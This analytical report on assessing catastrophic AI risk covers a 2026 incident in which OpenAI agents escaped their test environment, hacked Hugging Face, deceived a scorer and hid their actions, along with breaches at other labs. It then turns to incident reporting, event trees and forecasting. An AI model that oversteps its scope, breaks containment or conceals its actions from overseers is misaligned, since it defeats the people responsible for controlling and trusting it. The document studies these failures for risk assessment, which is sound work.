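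The evidence for the misaligned goal is fairly good. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages of the brief in which the Panel distinguishes random mistakes, which become rarer as a system becomes more competent, from actions that "consistently work together to achieve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions". Greater competence makes the second kind worse. Hundreds of agents worked for days to deceive a scorer without being asked to, which is hard to attribute to chance. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

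The agents were capable enough to break in, but their capability was limited. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers called the intrusion noisy, old-school and stoppable.

The third condition, that the environment allowed the breakout, is true almost by definition of any successful breach, so finding it afterwards adds little. It becomes useful if assessors can check it before a breach. The Panel names network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response as the layers that failed at OpenAI. An inspector could examine the same layers at another company.

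The three conditions can also be met to different degrees. All three were present, and the result was some stolen credentials and considerable embarrassment, so we can't predict from their presence how bad the next case will be. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page presenting the brief, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

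| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered another company's systems without a person directing each step | Finding | Disclosures by both companies |
| Agents tried to hide what they had done | Finding | Records that METR and Redwood examined |
| Training gave the agents the goal of cheating | Inference | OpenAI's investigation, and research on reward |
| More capable agents would be harder to stop | Projection | The same mechanisms, combined with greater ability |
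| People will lose control on a catastrophic scale | Not estimated | None that would support a number |

The Panel concludes that stopping these agents is no assurance that people can stop more capable ones. That is correct, but it would be correct even if the danger were very small. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles. Those are large differences, and his comparison is useful mainly because it specifies what investigators should look for in the next incident.

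### Neglected security, or training that creates goals

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two explanations of the breach. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that training may be producing agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand, and cover up what they did.

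*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. The monitoring system built to detect such behaviour missed the agents' coordination. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident.

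The case for the second reading starts with how developers train agents. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the task earns 1 point, getting caught loses 5, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. If the task is impossible within the rules, an obedient agent earns nothing, while one that breaks them earns 0.5 points on average (1 − 0.1 × 5). Training therefore strengthens rule-breaking. It would discourage rule-breaking if the monitor caught more than one violation in five, but further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

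This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish what happened at OpenAI. But Axios reported that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that the company's training may have inadvertently contributed. The model that rebuilt the message board had also trained on data that included the agents' earlier messages.

The two readings are compatible, because poor security explains how the agents got out and training might explain why they tried. To find out how much training contributed, researchers could put the same model in a secure environment and count its attempts to escape instead of its successes. If the attempts continued at the same rate, better security would have contained the agents without removing the cause of their attempts. Researchers could also put two versions of a model, one trained with rewards for impossible tasks and one without, in the same poorly secured environment.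 If only the version trained with those rewards broke out, training would be the likely cause. A third experiment would give agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the cheating stopped, the agents' goal would look like a narrow response to a badly designed test.

OpenAI has the models and the records needed to run these experiments. Outsiders mostly don't.

#### The objection that the company misbehaved

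In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treats a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its rules weakly, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They also argue that existing liability law is reason enough to act.

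Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the Panel also called the conduct malicious because the agents described the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and the logs record them carrying out the actions anyway and trying to hide them. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text is only plausible output, given the training data and the context, and doesn't reveal intentions.

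They are right that "willingly" goes further than the evidence supports. But the case for misalignment doesn't depend on what the agents felt or meant. An assessor can check whether runs with such text end in a break-in more often than other runs. If they do, the text is a useful warning sign, whatever caused it. The argument about liability also addresses a different question, because a court that holds OpenAI responsible still needs to know whether the company should fix its network, its training or both. The Panel points out that tort law has difficulty with losses too large for a single firm to cover.

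The question of how the Panel selected its case deserves more attention than it has received. The Panel picked the most dramatic incident of the year, and a single case can show that such incidents are possible but not that they are common.

### The breaches at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

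AISI reported a case involving more deception. In July, during a test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts this among three major incidents up to early September. AISI later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when testers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought it was in an exercise.

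Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The breaches involved five organisations, so one company's poor security is not a sufficient explanation. Either weak isolation is common in the industry or the models share some trait that makes them try to get past it, and quite possibly both are true. The investigations found extensive concealment at OpenAI but none in Anthropic's four cases, so assessors should not treat the breaches as five examples of one behaviour.

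All of these tests also asked models to hack, often with safeguards lowered, so they don't rule out Mitchell's explanation. Better evidence against it comes from ordinary tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes six further cases that OpenAI has disclosed. In one, a tester asked a model to find large lakes online. The model instead worked out the answer with a program, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, left more than 15,000 posts there, and created an account that closely resembled an administrator's.

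### How other industries count near misses

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looked to aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity for ways of managing such risks. The worst accidents in aviation and nuclear power are also too rare to provide much evidence, so both industries count near misses instead, a method called precursor analysis.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators understood the problem after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not been warned about the Ohio incident. They took more than two hours to find the fault, and part of the core melted.

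The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now reviews reported faults at all American reactors. For each, engineers take the failure as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. If a main pump broke down, for example, they ask how often the backup pump fails and how often operators make the wrong decision. The Commission counts the event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

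Suppose the engineers find 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The expected number of accidents is 20 × 1/1,000, or 0.02, which is a rate of one accident per 50,000 reactor-years. The engineers could not have estimated this rate by counting accidents, because there were none.

The aviation industry learned the same lesson in 1974. An airliner approaching Washington descended too early because its crew misunderstood a clearance, and it narrowly missed the ground. The airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a crew from another airline made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such errors confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator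 usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common an error is. Airlines measure that by counting errors in flight recorder data and dividing by the number of flights.

### What is missing for AI

To use this method, AI assessors would need to know how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong, and it is hard to decide what counts as one opportunity. By METR and Redwood's figures, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, which is 58% if each agent counts separately. But the agents copied one another, so it may be more accurate to count the whole group as one event. The denominator would then be the number of comparable evaluations at OpenAI and elsewhere, which nobody has published.

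They would also need a model of what happens after a breach. Nuclear engineers know how often backup pumps fail, but no one can calculate the chance that a breach like the one at Hugging Face would have led to a disaster if the agents had been somewhat more able, because that depends on what the agents would have tried to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a more modest method from intelligence work, called indications and warning. Analysts list signs of trouble in advance, such as agents deceiving their operators, then record which ones they see. This can show that the signs are accumulating, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster.

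Finally, near misses enter the record only if someone reports them. According to Moody, OpenAI apparently knew about the German wiki for months before it became public. Several disclosures came soon after OpenAI's first one in July, perhaps because other companies then searched their own records. Disclosures rose suddenly in the summer of 2026, but their dates alone don't show how much of the rise came from more breaches and how much from companies reporting a larger share of them.

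### The rule of three

The absence of a catastrophe also says something about its probability. The 3/*n* rule of thumb that limits the rate of sabotage in AISI's tests applies here too. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The derivation is short:

- If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
- The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
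- Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose companies have given AI agents 10 million tasks and none has caused a catastrophe. The rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion tasks the following year would produce about 300 catastrophes. Counting years is even less informative. After four years without an AI catastrophe, the upper limit on the annual probability is 53%, using the exact calculation because the 3/*n* approximation is too crude for such small numbers.

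The rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, which is rarely true of AI. If only the most recent 100,000 of the 10 million tasks used a model that was able to break out of its environment, the other 9.9 million are irrelevant to the danger. The limit for the new model is then 3 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. When the developer releases the next model, *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit. Giving the same model a new tool or wider access can also make earlier trials irrelevant.

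The trials must also be independent. A thousand agents that share a message board can fail together, so a thousand runs without an accident may provide little more evidence than one. Developers can still use the rule to work out how much experience a claim requires. To support the claim that an agent causes a certain kind of accident less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about 3 million independent tasks without such an accident, all with the system unchanged.

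### Incident databases and the duty to report

Public databases fill part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have, so it can record near misses. The OECD's entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is partly AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The entry attributes the attack to a "malfunction", a word Tucker and colleagues would dispute. The choice of word affects any later count of how often AI systems malfunction.

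Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run a tracker that sorts more than 1,000 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, by type of risk and severity of harm. Both the tracker and the database depend mainly on what journalists and other members of the public notice. They cover deepfakes and chatbot scandals well because the victims complain, but they can't include an AI agent's escape that a company detects and keeps secret. Such cases matter most for assessing catastrophic risk.

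A legal duty to report could bring such cases to light. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if it results in a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so this duty doesn't cover near misses. The Code of Practice goes somewhat further and gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Constantin notes that the EU's rules may still not cover the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally.

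California comes closer to requiring reports of near misses. Under SB 53, a developer must report within 15 days if a model deceived it to get around its controls, even if no one was hurt. The duty applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The clause arguably covers OpenAI's agents, because they deceived a scorer in a test of hacking, not of deception. But the developer, which has an obvious interest in finding no material increase in risk, is the first to decide whether there was one.

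In a pilot assessment in early 2026, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment with the voluntary participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary. METR concluded that agents already plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without their developer's permission. To calculate how often such incidents occur, companies would have to report how many tasks each version of a model had performed and every attempted escape, including those that failed. They already record much of this for billing and security, so reporting it would take only modest extra work. It would be harder to persuade a company to publish a rate that makes it look worse than a competitor that doesn't count its incidents.

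## Estimating how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be

Tests and incidents give assessors evidence about individual steps towards a catastrophe. To estimate the risk, they also need to know how many people would try to cause one, who might stop them, and how many people would die if nobody did. Engineers who work on spacecraft and nuclear reactors combine information like this using probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods for finding the chains of events that could end in disaster and estimating how likely and how damaging each one is.

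### A worked event tree

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever things could go more than one way. Each branch gets a conditional probability, meaning its probability if everything before it has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

The tree below follows a group that wants to start a pandemic and tries to use an AI model. The numbers are invented, except for the factor of 1.4 by which the model multiplies the group's chance of making a virus. That factor is the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

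| Step | Probability if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| A group sets out to start a pandemic in a given year | 20% |
| It gets past the model's safeguards | 50% |
| It makes a working virus with the model's help | 2.8% |
| It makes a working virus without the model's help | 2% |
| It releases the virus before anyone stops it | 50% |

The chance that the group releases a virus it made with the model's help is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.028 × 0.5, or 0.14% a year. If the safeguards hold, the group may still succeed on its own, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.10%. The total is 0.24% a year. Without the model, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.20%, so the model adds 0.04 percentage points.

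The assessor then estimates what a release would do.

| Outcome | Share of releases | Deaths | Share × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outbreak | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Epidemic | 18% | 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 |

A release kills about 218,000 people on average. The expected toll is therefore about 523 deaths a year (0.0024 × 218,080), and the model accounts for 87 of them. One release in 50 causes a pandemic, but pandemics account for 92% of the expected deaths.

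The trial's plausible range for the 1.4 figure ran from 0.74 to 2.62. At the top of that range, the model would add 353 expected deaths a year instead of 87, while at the bottom it would prevent 57, because its bad advice would make the group more likely to fail. The best experiment available doesn't settle whether this model makes the world more or less dangerous. The share of releases that become pandemics matters just as much, and nobody can run a trial to measure it. Raising that share from 2% to 10%, and lowering the share that become local outbreaks to match, would increase the 87 deaths to 407.

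Multiplying the probabilities of many steps magnifies small disagreements about each one. If two assessors agree on which ten steps lead to a catastrophe, but one gives each step a 50% chance and the other 70%, their overall estimates are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 35.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The author assumes that AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers plan. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase the author equates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly two million deaths per epidemic, and this assumption affects the result as much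 as the one about laboratory skills. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the full report and gave similar median estimates, with wide ranges. The assumed help from AI goes beyond what Hong and colleagues observed, though newer models may do better.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Assessors of cyberattacks at least have past attacks to count. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated the expected loss from each kind, in dollars per year, by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

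The experts first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. These estimates link test scores to harm, which a benchmark alone can't do. To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the range one expert had given and multiplied the values. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

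AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attacks, their success rate and the damage all contributed, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Part of that fall is probably an artefact of the estimates' ranges, which were narrower with AI than without it and so excluded some very large losses from the average.

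Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Either the simulated experts' estimates were too low or the humans' were too high, and there is no record of actual losses to show which.

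The model's largest increase at 2025 capabilities was for amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people. That result therefore depends more on the simulated experts' general knowledge than on any test score.

Better data would help, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that data are scarce even for cyberattacks because many firms don't disclose breaches, attackers don't report their failures, and both sides keep changing their methods. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree, and the models are already useful for that.

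### Orders of magnitude instead of exact figures

An AI model has no components with known failure rates, such as pumps or valves, and it may fail in ways that nobody has listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore asks assessors for broad probability bands rather than exact probabilities.

The assessors review a system's abilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and resources, and the parts of society it could affect. They use event trees to trace chains of events forwards, and fault trees to work backwards from a harm, such as a failed power grid, to what would have to go wrong first. Test results inform individual steps in these chains. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, for example, the assessors would count this as partial evidence of how likely an attacker would be to do the same.

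Each scenario then gets one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and a likelihood band, usually a factor of ten wide. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands avoid false precision, but the conversion discards a lot of information. Risk level 6 includes both a 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million, although the expected toll is 7 deaths in the first case and 350 in the second.

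When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate that someone can justify, to avoid understating the risk. As a result, a larger team will tend to report more risk, because it is more likely to include a pessimist. Their tool was still in early user testing when they described it, so it was too soon to say whether separate teams would reach similar results.

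### Asking experts, and scoring their answers

Both methods rely on expert judgment wherever data run out. This is accepted practice in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgment for reactors, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Structured elicitation is meant to gather what experts know without the usual distortions of a meeting, where people defer to whoever is senior or speaks first.

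In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that used three such rounds to assess catastrophic AI risks in late 2025. Murray and colleagues used a variant in which each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop and make final estimates alone. Even with this procedure, one expert mistakenly gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of their figure for attacks without AI, apparently by overlooking the baseline.

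In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their estimates would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
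|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against prompts designed to bypass a model's rules, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen customers and orders. The drop in the experts' estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% may be more useful to a government than either number, because the experts probably made many of the same errors in both.

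Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5% once that happened. However, when Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters later that year, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The panels and wording were not identical, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people don't always revise their estimates as they said they would.

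The 77 forecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, so we can check their accuracy.

| Median forecast of novices who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

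Forecasts of whether something will happen are often graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Forecasters have an incentive to report what they believe, because a person who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

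The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.001% scores almost exactly zero. A single ordinary question about an election would affect a forecaster's average score far more than that difference. To tell whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast, we would need hundreds of comparable cases. In 300 independent cases, we would expect three catastrophes at 1% and 0.3 at 0.1%.

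Forecasters who do well on questions with known answers can still disagree widely about questions without them. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters in the trial, the middle half of the estimates for a large outbreak ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

### Published probabilities of extinction

Researchers call a personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes people's alarm at learning that leading researchers routinely give figures of 10%, 20% or more. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Hubinger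 considered current models low-risk, so the estimate mostly concerns future models.

Earlier estimates include Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference and Toby Ord's figure in *The Precipice*. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of six conditional steps, much like the event tree above. He gave 65% to people being able to build AI agents with the relevant abilities by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to aligned agents being much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use, 65% to failures that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to those failures growing until humanity has lost power, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who used the same steps got results from far below 0.001% to more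 than 77%.

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who tried to persuade one another. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | 2008 | Extinction through superintelligent AI | By 2100 | 5% (median) |
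| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
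| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |

The rows differ in their definitions and time periods as well as their estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" only for extinction and others include lesser disasters. If each estimate is spread evenly over the years it covers, Hubinger's is at least 1% a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.005%, a difference of around 200 times. IDM reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at nearly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

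Tournament participants also estimated the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100 were 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. Months of debate barely narrowed such gaps. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters expected a system to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts were closer on this question, but the superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, so neither group's forecasts should be trusted automatically.

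Survey results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In another survey, about 60 self-selected respondents gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction under one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million under another, a 750,000-fold difference that can't reflect a settled belief.

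The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel to collect forecasts that people can check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who forecast AI's abilities, adoption and effects every month. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, both from any cause and with AI as the direct cause. Asking for both estimates makes it harder to give AI a higher risk than all causes combined.

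Some questions have answers that nobody can check, so the Forecasting Research Institute has also asked panellists to predict what other panellists will say. Their responses should be read as predictions about opinions rather than about the outcomes themselves. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally blurred this distinction, and the Institute corrected the text after commenters noticed.

### Are these numbers too unreliable for policy?

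In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine three ways to justify a probability estimate and argue that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with accidents. Humanity has not gone extinct before, and possible comparisons, such as the animals that humans wiped out, differ from the case of AI in too many ways. Another way is to calculate the probability from a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they know how many there are and how they move, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. Forecasters have no such record for rare and unprecedented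 events, and the arithmetic of the Brier score shows why it would take so long to build one.

One political argument against relying on forecasters' intuition is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and intuition doesn't provide those. A further concern is that an error in the probability of extinction does unusual damage because so much is at stake.

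They object to probabilities nobody can check, not to forecasting as such, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper on the Institute's expert panel. Their objection also doesn't depend on AI being unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They recommend institutional reform and more societal resilience, both of which a government could pursue without agreeing on a p(doom).

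People who defend the estimates reply that a decision implies a probability anyway. The restriction in the earlier example costs $5 billion a year and would save $100 billion a year if the models are dangerous. A government that permanently refuses it is acting as if the chance of danger were below 5%. If the government writes down its estimate, others can criticize that estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that rough figures with documented reasons are better than just calling something "plausible", which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

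This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is accurate. The government's refusal implies only a probability somewhere below 5%. Publishing a number also helps critics only if it comes with steps they can dispute, such as Carlsmith's six. Readers given only "10%" can't tell which premise to challenge, whoever the estimate comes from.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument about single figures for extinction, which should not go into a cost-benefit calculation as if they were accident rates. Their argument is weaker against estimates for parts of a scenario, such as the chance that a novice completes a laboratory task. That chance has a reference class, and forecasters find out if they got it wrong. The wide spread of extinction estimates isn't evidence of safety. If informed people disagree about whether a risk is 0.4% or 10%,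 a government has no more reason to assume zero than to assume 10%.

### Choosing a policy without a single probability

Assessors can calculate with a range of probabilities instead of a single best guess. Suppose the probability of each of the four steps on the model-assisted path in the event tree could be anywhere from half to twice the stated value. The yearly chance of a release on that path would then range from about 0.009% to 2.2%. If a safeguard is worth its cost even at the bottom of the range, the government can adopt it without settling which estimate is right.

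Scenario analysis leaves out probabilities altogether. Assessors describe several futures in enough detail to work out how each policy would perform, and the government looks for a policy that does tolerably in all of them. The table gives invented costs for three policies, including both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy itself.

| Cost in billions of dollars | AI progress slows | It continues as now | It accelerates sharply |
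|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| Outside tests, with a pause if a model fails | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| An immediate cap on training | 60 | 50 | 70 |

Testing is never the cheapest policy, but at worst it costs $30 billion more than the best choice would have, compared with $60 billion for the cap and $330 billion for no new rules. Decision theorists call this difference regret, and a cautious government might choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

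A government that prefers to minimise expected cost can use the same table to see how precisely it needs to know the probabilities. Testing has a lower expected cost than having no new rules if the chance of sharp acceleration is above about 1.6%. It has a lower expected cost than the cap if that chance is below 54%, or below 65% if progress would otherwise slow. Two ministers who put the chance at 5% and 40% can therefore agree on testing. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if one of them put the chance outside these limits.

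The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the scenarios. If an official adds a fourth column in which humanity dies out unless there is a cap, the cap will have the lowest regret, however far-fetched that scenario is. Leaving the column out amounts to giving that scenario a probability of zero. Assessors therefore have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, though that is easier than choosing between a probability of 2% and one of 3%.

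Bengio and colleagues use both scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 Safety Report, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, for example for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They don't give a probability of catastrophe. Their team included people on both sides of the dispute. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter, Kapoor and Bommasani were among the writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

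The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no number for catastrophe either, and its executive summary has no comparable set of scenarios. In the part on AI agents, the Panel says only that agents will soon finish work that takes programmers days or weeks if the length of the software tasks they can complete keeps growing at the current rate.

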